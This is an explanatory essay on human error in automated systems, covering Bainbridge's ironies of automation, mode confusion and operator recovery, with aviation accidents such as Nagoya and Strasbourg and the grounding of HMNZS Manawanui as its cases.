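# Human error in automated systems and recovery when automation fails

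## What is left for people to do when a task is automated?

Automation is the use of a machine or program, following fixed rules or learned behaviour, to do part of a task that a person used to do. It seldom removes people altogether. Pilots supervise autopilots, nurses set up drug pumps, drivers watch over cars that steer themselves, and programmers review the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The operator is the person who supervises the automation and has to step in when it goes wrong. Operators make some errors that people doing the whole job by hand could not make, and these errors can do the most harm just after the automation fails, when the operator has to recover the system.

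Discussions of this subject usually start with *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She argued that automation does not get rid of the operator and can make what remains of the job harder. The paper appeared four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear power station, where operator errors had played a part. According to Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), managers, designers and regulators responded to the accident by calling for the removal of human operators from such systems. By late 2016, Google Scholar listed about 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems she described were still unsolved.

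### The leftover tasks

Bainbridge saw two problems with designers automating as much as possible because they think operators are unreliable and inefficient. Designers make errors too, and their errors can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. And they can automate only what they know how to, so the operator has to do the rest. In one plant, for example, normal running and shut-down might be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. Nobody chose these manual duties to suit a person, and often nobody has thought much about what help the operator will need with them.

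Besides these leftover tasks, the operator has two standing ones. One is to monitor the automation and notice if it stops working correctly. The other is to take over when that happens, or to call someone more experienced who can.

Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching an automatic plant, because they lack the mental picture of the process that a person in manual control builds up over time. That picture comes from earlier predictions and decisions rather than a list of readings, and it includes where the process is heading, what the last adjustment should have done, and what to do next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Without such a picture, someone responding to an alarm must either act on very little information or spend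 time finding out more. Skill also fades with disuse, and a takeover usually calls for more skill than ordinary running because something is already wrong.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in some ways the worse job, although it looks easier. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

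The company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgement of the results is.

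Bainbridge summed this up as the paradox that automating a process gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process can do. She argued from other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own. Some direct evidence already existed. Strauch cites work by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, who found that people detected system failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one. Bainbridge also cautioned that people in manual control notice odd behaviour in the variables they are controlling but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes elsewhere.

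### How much the machine does

Bainbridge wrote mostly about plants where the machine ran the whole process and the person stood by, but much automation takes over less of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

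A hospital ward can have all four kinds of automation. A bedside monitor gathers information by tracking a patient's pulse and blood pressure and drawing attention to abnormal values. A program analyzes those values along with other symptoms and proposes a diagnosis. The same program, or another one, chooses an action by recommending a drug and a dose, and an infusion pump carries out the action by delivering the drug. The hospital can automate any of these steps without the others. A physician may choose the treatment after an automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis herself and let a program select the treatment.

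The machine's share of the work can also vary within a single stage. At the choosing stage, a program might list several treatments for the physician to pick from. It might instead select one and wait for her consent, proceed with it unless she vetoes it, or proceed without asking.

The degree of automation combines these two dimensions. Other things being equal, one system has a higher degree of automation than another if the machine takes on more of the stages, reaches a later stage, or does more of the work within a stage. This definition only ranks systems, and it cannot rank every pair. Suppose one system makes the diagnosis entirely by itself but leaves treatment to the physician, while another leaves the diagnosis to her and suggests a few treatments. There is no agreed way to decide which is more automated.

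Researchers use the ranking mostly to ask whether people handle a failure worse when the machine had been doing more. Its value for this purpose is disputed, and Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear power, have described such frameworks as abstractions "suffering a crisis of confidence". Still, the four stages help show where Bainbridge's paradox applies. If the machine only gathers readings, the physician still makes the diagnosis, chooses the drug and gives it, and this work keeps her aware of the patient's condition. If the machine does all four, she is in the same position as Bainbridge's plant operator.

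### Slips, mistakes and what the operator knows

The word "error" covers at least two different things, which the psychologist James Reason distinguished by what the person intended. *To Err is Human* (2000), an influential US report on patient safety from the Institute of Medicine, applied his terms to medicine. In a slip, the person intends the right action but does something else, as when a physician means to write 1 mg and writes 10 mg. (Reason calls it a lapse if the failure is one of memory, and so invisible to an onlooker.) In a mistake, the person acts as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a physician misdiagnoses a patient and so prescribes the wrong drug. Patients can die of either, but the two need different remedies. For example, a prescribing program that rejects tenfold overdoses will catch the slip but not the misdiagnosis.

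Mistakes involving automation often start from an error in the operator's mental model, which is the idea of how a system works that they use to explain and predict its behaviour. If a nurse wrongly believes that a pump will sound an alarm whenever its tubing is blocked, she will take silence to mean that the tubing is clear.

A sound mental model is not enough, because the operator also has to know what is going on right now. The term for this is situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a definition by the engineer Mica Endsley that divides it into three levels:

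- Perception: an anaesthetist sees that the patient's blood pressure is rising.
- Comprehension: she realises that it is rising because a pump is delivering too much of a drug.
- Projection: she foresees that it will reach a dangerous level within minutes unless she stops the pump.

An operator can have the first level, perception, without comprehension or projection, and people often lose track of what is happening this way even when the display is working. Bainbridge's operators seem to have come in early mostly to gain the other two levels. An operator can read the current values on a screen at a glance, but needs longer to work out what they mean and what will happen next.

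Mental models are fairly stable, while situation awareness has to change as the situation does. The National Academies committee pointed out that automation can shift facts from one to the other. An operator can learn a fixed division of labour between person and machine once, but has to keep track of who is doing what if duties pass back and forth during the work.

### What counts as an automation failure

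The Institute of Medicine's report describes a heart procedure for which a nurse had set up three infusion devices. One was a slightly different model from those she had used before. The anaesthesiologist arrived late from another operation and only glanced over them. About halfway through, the patient's blood pressure rose. While trying to bring it down, the anaesthesiologist found that one device had let its drug flow freely into the patient, causing an overdose. The patient recovered. By the time the hospital reviewed the case two weeks later, engineers had tested the pump and found it accurate, and someone had thrown the tubing away. The anaesthesiologist was sure the tubing had been inserted incorrectly. The nurse thought he should have checked the equipment properly. Nobody could establish whether the cause was the tubing, the rate setting or a malfunction.

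When a device does not do what the situation calls for during an operation, somebody has to deal with it. Whether the device malfunctioned or worked as designed makes little difference to what the patient needs at that moment. For this reason, "automation failure" in this field covers any case in which the automation does not do what the situation needs, including cases where it works as designed in conditions that its designers did not foresee.

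The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of the second sort. Its MCAS program pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to stalling, for 8.5 seconds at a time, repeating for as long as the indication lasted. In the crashes of a Lion Air and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, the sensor reading was false and MCAS responded as programmed. In a sense the automation did not fail, but that distinction was no use to the pilots. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, observe that a person watching the same signal would have seen it indicate a stall from the start of the flight while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, and would have concluded that the sensor was broken, which MCAS had no way to do.

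Skraaning and Jamieson have tried to bring some order to this wide territory with a classification in four parts. Most of the examples here come from a set of aviation accidents and incidents that Randall Mumaw compiled and that they then sorted:

- Elementary failure, the loss of a function. On Midwest Express Flight 490, ice on the instruments deprived the crew of a reliable airspeed reading.
- Systemic failure, in which equipment, logic and automatic functions interact badly. On Air Transat Flight 236, an automatic system compensated for a failing component and so hid the failure from the crew. Bainbridge had warned of this in 1983.
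- Breakdown of the interaction between person and machine. On Asiana Airlines Flight 214, the automation was in a mode that the pilots did not expect, a mode being a state that determines how the machine responds to a given input.
- Human and organisational slips or misconceptions. On Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, the crew switched off an automatic function without meaning to.

Skraaning and Jamieson use "slip" more loosely in that last category than Reason does, since they also include inadequate training, fatigue and poor company policy. The categories sort mechanisms, meaning recognisable patterns in how things go wrong, rather than whole accidents, so one accident can appear in more than one category. Asiana 214 also appears under systemic failure because the automation was working as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for.

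Van Paassen and colleagues also have four classes, but they sort failures by how the automation works rather than by the symptoms of a design problem. They count a faulty sensor as a basic failure, like a broken motor, whereas Skraaning and Jamieson listed it as systemic. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would rather set the categories aside and ask whether the display showed the crew what the automation was doing, regardless of whether anything had broken. Skraaning and Jamieson think this limits the profession to repairing displays after accidents.

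Another complaint is about the fourth category, which Skraaning and Jamieson keep separate from the problems that automation causes. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants to place failures within the whole system of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questions how well the concept holds up as the system's boundaries widen, and worries that its language may leave operators open to blame. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded some entries in response but refused to widen the concept much further. They argue that if every unwelcome outcome counts as an automation failure, experimenters can no longer agree on what they are testing.

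Experiments on driving automation currently seem to include few systemic failures, in which the automation may mask the trouble until late. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of driving automation studies in which Kanaan and Donmez matched 93 cases to the classification. In 82 of them the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used a systemic failure. There is therefore little evidence about how drivers respond to such failures, however many takeover experiments there are.

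## Which human errors exist only because of automation?

Pilots made many errors before cockpits had much automation. In 1947, after investigators had attributed a number of military crashes to pilot error, Fitts and Jones studied what pilots were doing wrong. They found that pilots quite often misread an instrument or operated the wrong control, especially when busy, and that these errors resulted from the design of the displays and the layout of the controls, according to Woods and Cook in *Perspectives on Human Error*.

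Automation removes many chances to make such errors, since a pilot who is not moving a control cannot move the wrong one. It also creates chances for other errors, which fall into five groups according to when they happen. Each group closely resembles a kind of error that people make in manual work.

| When it happens | Closest error in manual work | What automation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the machine up | Misreading a chart or setting a dial wrongly | The machine carries out the wrong entry exactly, sometimes much later, and may pass it on to the displays that people use for checking |
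| Keeping track of its state | Operating the wrong control | The right control has the wrong effect, because the machine is in another mode |
| Watching it | Overlooking a change in an instrument | The operator is no longer making the adjustments that would reveal the change |
| Using its advice | Trusting a colleague who is mistaken | The advice is right so often that checking it seems a waste of time |
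| Taking over | Relieving a colleague without a proper handover | The machine may give no account of what it was doing, or may still be doing it |

An operator who is watching an automated system may notice little. One night in 1991, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 let the aircraft roll slowly. The crew did not realise until it had banked past 90 degrees, but they recovered. The journalist David Learmount described the case in *Flight International* in 1996, in an article about a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) review of automated cockpits. Pilots flying by hand have also drifted into a bank in the dark, but they have to keep looking at their instruments to fly at all.

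### A wrong longitude at Sydney

The inertial navigation system of an Airbus A330 needs a starting position before each flight. It then calculates where the aircraft is by adding up the movements it senses, so an error in the starting position carries through to every later result. On 10 March 2015, the captain of an AirAsia X flight from Sydney to Kuala Lumpur, who had about 22,580 hours of flying experience, copied the position from a sign outside the cockpit window. The longitude was 151°9.8′ east, but he typed 15°19.8′ east, which set the starting position off Cape Town, about 11,000 km away.

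The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X 9M-XXM* (2016), traced how the error got past one check after another:

- The navigation system probably displayed a request to realign it. This looked much like the routine request to align, and the captain believed that some of the airline's A330s needed the same step twice.
- The first officer looked over the entries when he came back from inspecting the outside of the aircraft. He rarely found errors in this check, and he did not find this one.
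- Both pilots compared the distances in the flight computer with those on the paper flight plan. They matched, because before take-off the computer worked them out from the planned route and not from the aircraft's position.
- Both pilots saw that satellite positioning was active, with high accuracy, and took this as confirmation. Later, while the aircraft was taxiing, the system compared the satellite data with the false position and rejected the satellite data.
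- The three navigation units agreed with one another, since all three had started from the same false position.
- The main heading indicators also agreed with one another, although they were all wrong by about 38 degrees. Only the small standby compass was independent of them. The pilots' habit was to compare it silently and say "check".

A navigator working with a pencil can write down a wrong longitude just as easily, but he will notice the mistake as soon as he plots the position and sees that it is off South Africa. On the A330, several of the checks compared the wrong longitude with copies of the same wrong value.

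Just after take-off, a false terrain warning startled both pilots. The first officer engaged the autopilot at about 400 feet, and it turned the aircraft left, towards the departure path of the parallel runway, while the displays showed the heading the pilots expected. An air traffic controller noticed the turn and held another aircraft on the ground.

The pilots now had to find a fault that no warning message identified. The first officer, who had recently trained for frozen airspeed sensors, suspected something similar. He decided to reset the three navigation units, but a radio call interrupted him before he had properly confirmed this with the captain. He switched off two of them. The autopilot and automatic thrust stopped working, and the captain's main display lost most of its information. By then the cloud over Sydney was too low for a landing by eye, so controllers guided the aircraft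 to Melbourne, where the crew landed safely at the second attempt. Engineers found no fault in the equipment.

### Working against the autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which put the automatic flight system into go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and pilots operate it with the same movement that reduces thrust. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the 100 seconds that followed in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

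The captain saw the mode change almost at once and told the first officer to disengage it. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the two men (the recordings do not show which) switched on both autopilots, probably to bring the aircraft back down to its normal approach path. But the system was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

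The control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail. The autopilot could also tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface that holds the elevators, and it kept doing so while the first officer overpowered it by pushing on the wheel. In about 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees in the nose-up direction, close to its limit. At first the effects of the two surfaces roughly cancelled out, and when the first officer reduced thrust the aircraft even began to descend, so pushing seemed to work. The captain told him to push more, and twice warned him that go-around mode was still on. To leave that mode, the crew had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways control. They seem not to have known that pressing the landing mode button was not enough.

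The first officer disconnected the autopilots 44 seconds after the slip, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. He told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Then an anti-stall function increased the thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took the controls and pushed the wheel fully forward, without success. He gave up the landing and applied full thrust. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

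Pushing was understandable. The captain had flown Boeing 747s and may have thought he could overpower the autopilot by hand. The A300 also let pilots assist the autopilot with the control wheel in some phases of an approach. In most other modes, a hard push would have disconnected the autopilot. According to Learmount, the European certification rules required an exception for go-around mode to protect automatic landings in very poor visibility, when pilots were supposed to keep their hands off the controls. The authorities dropped that requirement in March 1996 because of the accident.

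The crew also had no sound to warn them that the stabiliser was moving. Airbus had included one while developing the A300-600, but British regulators asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever an autopilot was in command. The trim wheels beside the pilots still turned with the stabiliser, but the cockpit was dark and the wheels were not always in view.

### What changes when the machine acts by itself

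Both cases began with slips that people have always made, a mistyped number and a finger on the wrong lever. Mode errors are not new either, since anyone who has typed a sentence with caps lock on has made one. But the typist turned caps lock on herself, she can see the mistake in the next letter, and nothing more happens once she stops typing.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found that automation surprises, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an instruction just beforehand, the crew's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three were present in the Nagoya accident. Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour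 rather than from the displays, when there may be little time left to recover.

Strictly speaking, few of the errors in the table exist only because of automation. The lapses of attention and memory behind them are old, but automation can now delay their effects, spread them more widely and keep them from being noticed. Nagoya comes closest to a wholly new error. Two pilots can also pull against each other on the controls, but each can feel the other pulling and tell him to stop. The first officer felt resistance in the wheel but had no such signal that the stabiliser was moving.

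### Fewer errors, but worse ones?

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation at the University of Miami, proposed in *Reflections on Human Error* (1989) that automation changes the type and severity of human error rather than eliminating it, and may lead to fewer but more critical errors. *Weiner's Laws*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes a shorter version from his list of maxims: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors."

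The longitude error at Sydney is a good example. Airbus advised pilots to adjust the position with keys that step each value up or down from the airport's stored coordinates, which makes a large error slow to enter. A pilot who types the number instead can enter a position on another continent in seconds.

Removing small errors makes people safer, but it raises the share of the remaining errors that are serious. Automation also adds some serious errors, as Nagoya shows, so its overall effect on safety depends on how many it adds and how many accidents it prevents.

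Accident counts have not settled how many human errors exist only because of automation. The FAA's review team listed 24 accidents and serious incidents in which automation, or its effect on the pilots, had played a significant part. Thirteen involved Airbus aircraft and six involved Boeing aircraft. But such a list leaves out how many flights each type of aircraft made, and it cannot include the accidents that automation prevented. It shows that the problem is real, but not whether automated aircraft crash more or less often than others.

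The figures for wrong starting positions are more informative, though they cover only one type of error. Airbus had reports of 13 such events worldwide between January 2010 and the ATSB report in 2016. All 13 were on aircraft without an upgrade that Airbus had recommended since 2013, which takes the position from satellites or rejects a manual entry that disagrees with them. About 46 per cent of the 515 aircraft concerned had the upgrade. In every case the crew turned back or went to a nearby airport, and landed by eye. These errors were very large but rare, and none led to a crash, so the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does.

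Automation has probably made flying safer overall. Woods and Sarter, who are severe critics of cockpit design, accept that it has had positive effects on safety and that accidents of the kind they study are relatively rare. Airline flying became much safer over the decades in which automation spread, which counts against the 1980 suggestion by Wiener and his NASA colleague Renwick Curry that flight-deck automation might already have passed its optimum point. However, engines, terrain warnings and training improved over the same period, so we cannot tell from the trend how much of the gain came from automation. Wiener (1989) found that crews of the new aircraft were generally enthusiastic about flying them but had mixed feelings about the effect on workload and errors. Wiener (1990) thought that the cockpit findings would probably hold in nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing too. The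 balance between errors removed and errors added may differ between these fields.

### The dispute over the label

Some researchers distrust the idea of listing human errors. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, argue that attributing an error to someone is a social and psychological process, not an objective, technical one. People do it after they know the outcome, which distorts their judgement. In one study that Woods and Cook cite, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthesiologists descriptions of care that differed only in the outcome. The anaesthesiologists consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as acceptable when it was neutral. Baruch Fischhoff found in experiments that people who know an outcome also overestimate how foreseeable it was, even after being warned about this tendency.

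The practical objection to the label "human error" is that it ends investigations too early. Accident analyses find that human performance contributed to about 70 to 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, and Woods and Sarter object that some people read this as a reason to remove the human, retrain the pilots or write more procedures. They prefer to describe these events as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. The Nagoya inquiry supports looking beyond the pilots. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission named twelve contributing factors, including the first officer's slip and the captain's delay in taking over, but also the position of the lever, the missing warning, unclear manuals and a modification that the airline had not yet installed.

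Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) go further in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, saying that their field has treated the variability of human performance as a liability, when it keeps systems working in conditions the designers did not imagine. The Sydney flight partly supports this view. No checklist covered what had happened to the aircraft. The controller had the pilots read out their standby compass, worked out how far off the main indicators were, and used the difference to steer them clear of other traffic. But the first officer also improvised when he switched off the navigation units, which made things worse.

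Blaming designers instead of operators still relies on hindsight. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable in which wise people accuse the managers and designers. The accused protest that they did not know what the consequences would be, and the wise people have no good answer.

The list of errors is useful even without the blame, because designers need to know what kinds of error to expect. Woods and Cook themselves say that researchers are very poor at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be, but often good at predicting what kind they will be. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews of Airbus aircraft got into serious trouble when their control inputs conflicted with the automatic flight system and left the stabiliser far out of position. By 1991 there was good reason to expect the same conflict to happen again, though nobody could have predicted when or to which crew. In June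 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and China Airlines decided to wait until its flight control computers needed repair. The Commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of its dangerous state at Nagoya.

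## How do people lose track of what the machine is set to do?

The captain at Nagoya knew which mode the automatic flight system was in, but the crew seem not to have known how to get out of it. Other operators know the machine's rules well but are wrong about which mode it is in. Describing the machine as a set of states makes it easier to distinguish these two problems.

### Two states treated as one

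A machine with modes has a set of states. For each input in each state, a rule determines what the machine does and which state it goes to next. An input can be a button press, but also a sensor reading or the end of a countdown.

The operator's mental model of the machine has fewer states and rules than the machine itself. It has to be simpler, because an airliner's flight computer has more combinations of settings than anyone could keep in mind, and most of the differences between them don't matter to the person flying.

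A simplified view of a machine treats several of its states as one. This is harmless as long as those states respond the same way to every input. If two of them respond differently to the same input, the operator cannot tell which response to expect and may make a mode error. The error may not happen for years, because the input has to arrive while the machine is in the less familiar state.

The engineer Asaf Degani, who studied mode confusion at NASA, used car cruise control to explain how people lose track of a machine's setting. If a driver sets the cruise control to 60 mph and then presses the accelerator to overtake at 75, the cruise control stays engaged in most cars. The speed follows her foot, just as it would if she had cancelled the cruise control, so she may think of both states as "I am driving".

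| State of the car | At 75 mph, foot on the accelerator | After the driver lifts her foot |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control cancelled | Speed follows the pedal | The car keeps slowing down |
| Cruise control set to 60 mph but overridden | Speed follows the pedal | The car slows to 60 mph and stays there |

Suppose a driver sets cruise control to 60 mph, then uses the accelerator to drive at 75 for ten minutes. When she takes an exit, she lifts her foot and expects the car to keep slowing. It slows to 60, just as it would with cruise control off, but then holds that speed on the ramp. She touched no wrong control, but lifting her foot would have been right only with cruise control off. She can recover by braking, which cancels cruise control, so the error usually does no more than frighten her.

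The driver may never have learned that the cruise control stays engaged when she accelerates, so her mental model lacks that state. Or she may know this but have forgotten, after ten minutes, that she had switched it on. Trippe and Mauro (2015) make the same distinction for pilots in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, where surprise comes either from a wrong mental model or from wrong information going into it. Teaching the driver how cruise control works would help only in the first case.

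### One window for two quantities

A display can also make two states look alike. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) described an airliner in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window, depending on the mode. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken, but they looked almost the same in the window, so the pilot had to check a separate mode indication to know what the digits meant.

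On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 with a window of this kind, was approaching Strasbourg in the dark. The crew needed a descent angle of about 3.3 degrees, which at 145 knots means losing about 850 feet a minute. In vertical speed mode, entering "33" sets a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. The aircraft descended at about that rate and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

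The French commission of inquiry could not determine with certainty why the aircraft had descended so fast, although people often cite the crash as a plain case of mode error because the numbers match so well. The commission judged a crew error (confusing the two modes or selecting the wrong value) fairly probable, and a control panel failure very unlikely but possible. It also found that the crew, who did not correct the descent, had changed their approach plan late and had a sudden peak of work just as the descent began.

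I think mode error is still the best explanation of the evidence, because it accounts for the exact rate without requiring a rare fault.

 

### Mode changes that nobody asked for

A driver can at least remember setting the cruise control, and pilots could do the same with early autopilots, which changed mode only when a pilot told them to. According to Sarter and Woods, later systems also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a preset altitude that the system then holds. They also change mode when the aircraft exceeds a protective limit. If a pilot of a Boeing 737-300 commands too steep a climb and the speed goes out of range, the system drops the commanded climb rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The mode may also change because the other pilot made an entry, which the system accepts without requiring both pilots to agree.

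An ordinary instruction can also change the mode as a side effect. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Its automation had gone into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps its speed by pitching down, regardless of any altitude limits the crew have programmed. Pilots could select this mode directly, but it also came on if they dialled in a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was inside that band, so he had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew did not discover the change until 10 seconds before impact, which was too late for the idling engines to recover.

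The pilot expected dialling in a lower altitude to always have the same effect, but the machine had two rules for it. Which rule applied depended on how far the aircraft was from the target altitude he was about to replace. Indirect mode changes like this make it much harder to keep track of the mode, because remembering one's own actions is no longer enough.

### What airline pilots could not predict

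Sarter and Woods studied how common such gaps were among working pilots. They first asked 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline to describe times when the flight management system, the computer system that can fly a programmed route, had surprised them. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprise than of how often they happened.

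The replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Another 38 concerned the logic of the mode that flies a calculated descent path, which many pilots said they could not picture. In one case, controllers had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the crew started the descent, the computer flew it at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path.

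Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews picked up the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many had trouble when something unusual happened. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during take-off but be unable to use that knowledge when asked about abandoning a take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge.

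In the experiment that followed, 20 airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in regular airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as both the other pilot and the controller. The researchers built the flight around the problems from the survey, and during quiet periods they asked the pilots what the system would do next or how they would handle a particular event.

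Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse on the less usual ones:

- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless he disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step when they described what they would do. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know the reason.
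- **Predicting the mode display during take-off.** Five pilots expected both of the main indications. Three could not predict any.
- **Leaving approach mode.** Once the aircraft has locked on to the landing beams, there are three ways to leave this mode. Three pilots knew them all and seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would work, which it does not.
- **Noticing a lost signal.** The researchers switched off the beam that guides the descent, and its indication disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display.

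Experience helped less than one might expect, as the experienced pilots and the trainees differed greatly on only three of the tasks. But the experienced pilots were much better at remembering to engage a mode after entering a new target. Two of the 14 forgot at least once, compared with five of the six trainees.

Some of these results come from what pilots said they would do, which may differ from what they would have done. Two insisted that they would have held the throttles back by hand. But the questions also told the pilots which part of the system to think about, a hint they would not get in a real emergency. The sample was small and the aircraft is now old, so the percentages should not be applied to today's pilots. The finding that seems most likely to last is that routine flying had not shown the pilots the gaps in their knowledge, as one acknowledged afterwards when he or she said,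 "I never knew that I did not know this."

### Where pilots look, and who notices first

The 1993 experiment could not show whether pilots who missed a mode change had failed to look at the display or had looked without understanding it. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight and found that both happen. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode indications. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was on, and they often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at the indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

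Pilots who watch speed and altitude can catch a wrong mode, but only after the aircraft has begun to do the wrong thing. Trippe and Mauro found this pattern in reports that US airline crews filed with a national safety database in 2012. Of 558 reports that mentioned automation, 234 described a surprise. In 149 of those, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. The mode change itself was the surprise in only ten.

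Pilots usually detected the problem first, but when the aircraft had strayed sideways off course, air traffic controllers noticed before the crew 63 per cent of the time. That figure may be too high, because pilots have more reason to file a report once a controller has caught the deviation.

Trippe and Mauro identified the source of 213 of the surprises and traced 140 of those to the pilots' actions. In 73 of the 140 cases, the pilots were trying to carry out a controller's instruction, often one that meant reprogramming the route, which suggests that the errors were not simply careless. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when such instructions are frequent and pilots have little time to check entries, while 13 per cent came during cruise.

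Most of these crews recovered without much trouble. Where Trippe and Mauro could tell how the aircraft was being flown, pilots took manual control in 45 per cent of cases and used some form of automation to recover in the rest. A surprise is therefore often harmless if the crew has enough height, room and time to deal with it.

### The loss of HMNZS Manawanui

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* was surveying uncharted water near a reef on the south side of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. When trouble began, the crew had about three minutes to respond. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed what happened from the ship's voyage recorder and the evidence of 64 witnesses.

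Two azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction, drove and steered the ship. The crew had been switching between steering with the thruster controls, which they called having the ship "in hand", and leaving the steering to the autopilot. The Court worked out which mode the ship was in from how the thrusters moved. In autopilot, the starboard thruster steered while the port one stayed in line with the ship, whereas both turned when the ship was in hand.

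At 18:11 the crew turned the ship by hand on to a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef. At about 18:13 they put the ship back on autopilot. The next turn, to starboard, was due less than two minutes later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch uses the thruster controls to turn to starboard. The thrusters do not follow, and the ship stays on 340 degrees |
| 18:15:53 | He has turned the controls to 90 degrees and raised the power to about 75 per cent |
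| 18:15:57 | He tells his supervisor that he has no steering to starboard |
| 18:16:43 | He orders the thrusters astern at 80 per cent power, to stop the ship |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100 per cent, but both thrusters are still pushing ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The captain arrives on the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengage the autopilot and regain control of the thrusters |

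The error was made worse because the controls still partly worked. In autopilot the thrusters did not respond to the direction the officer ordered, but their power went up. The ship had been doing about 6 knots, and his attempts to stop it drove it faster towards the reef. It travelled another 365 metres after first touching the bottom, hitting it several times, before it stuck.

The bridge team concluded that the thrusters had failed. They had reason to suspect this, because a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and just over a minute before the failed turn the officer and his supervisor had been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns. They shut down the engines, tried the backup controls and got no response, which also fitted a thruster failure. Nearly ten minutes after the grounding, someone asked about taking the ship out of auto. The recorder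 then picked up a voice saying, "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

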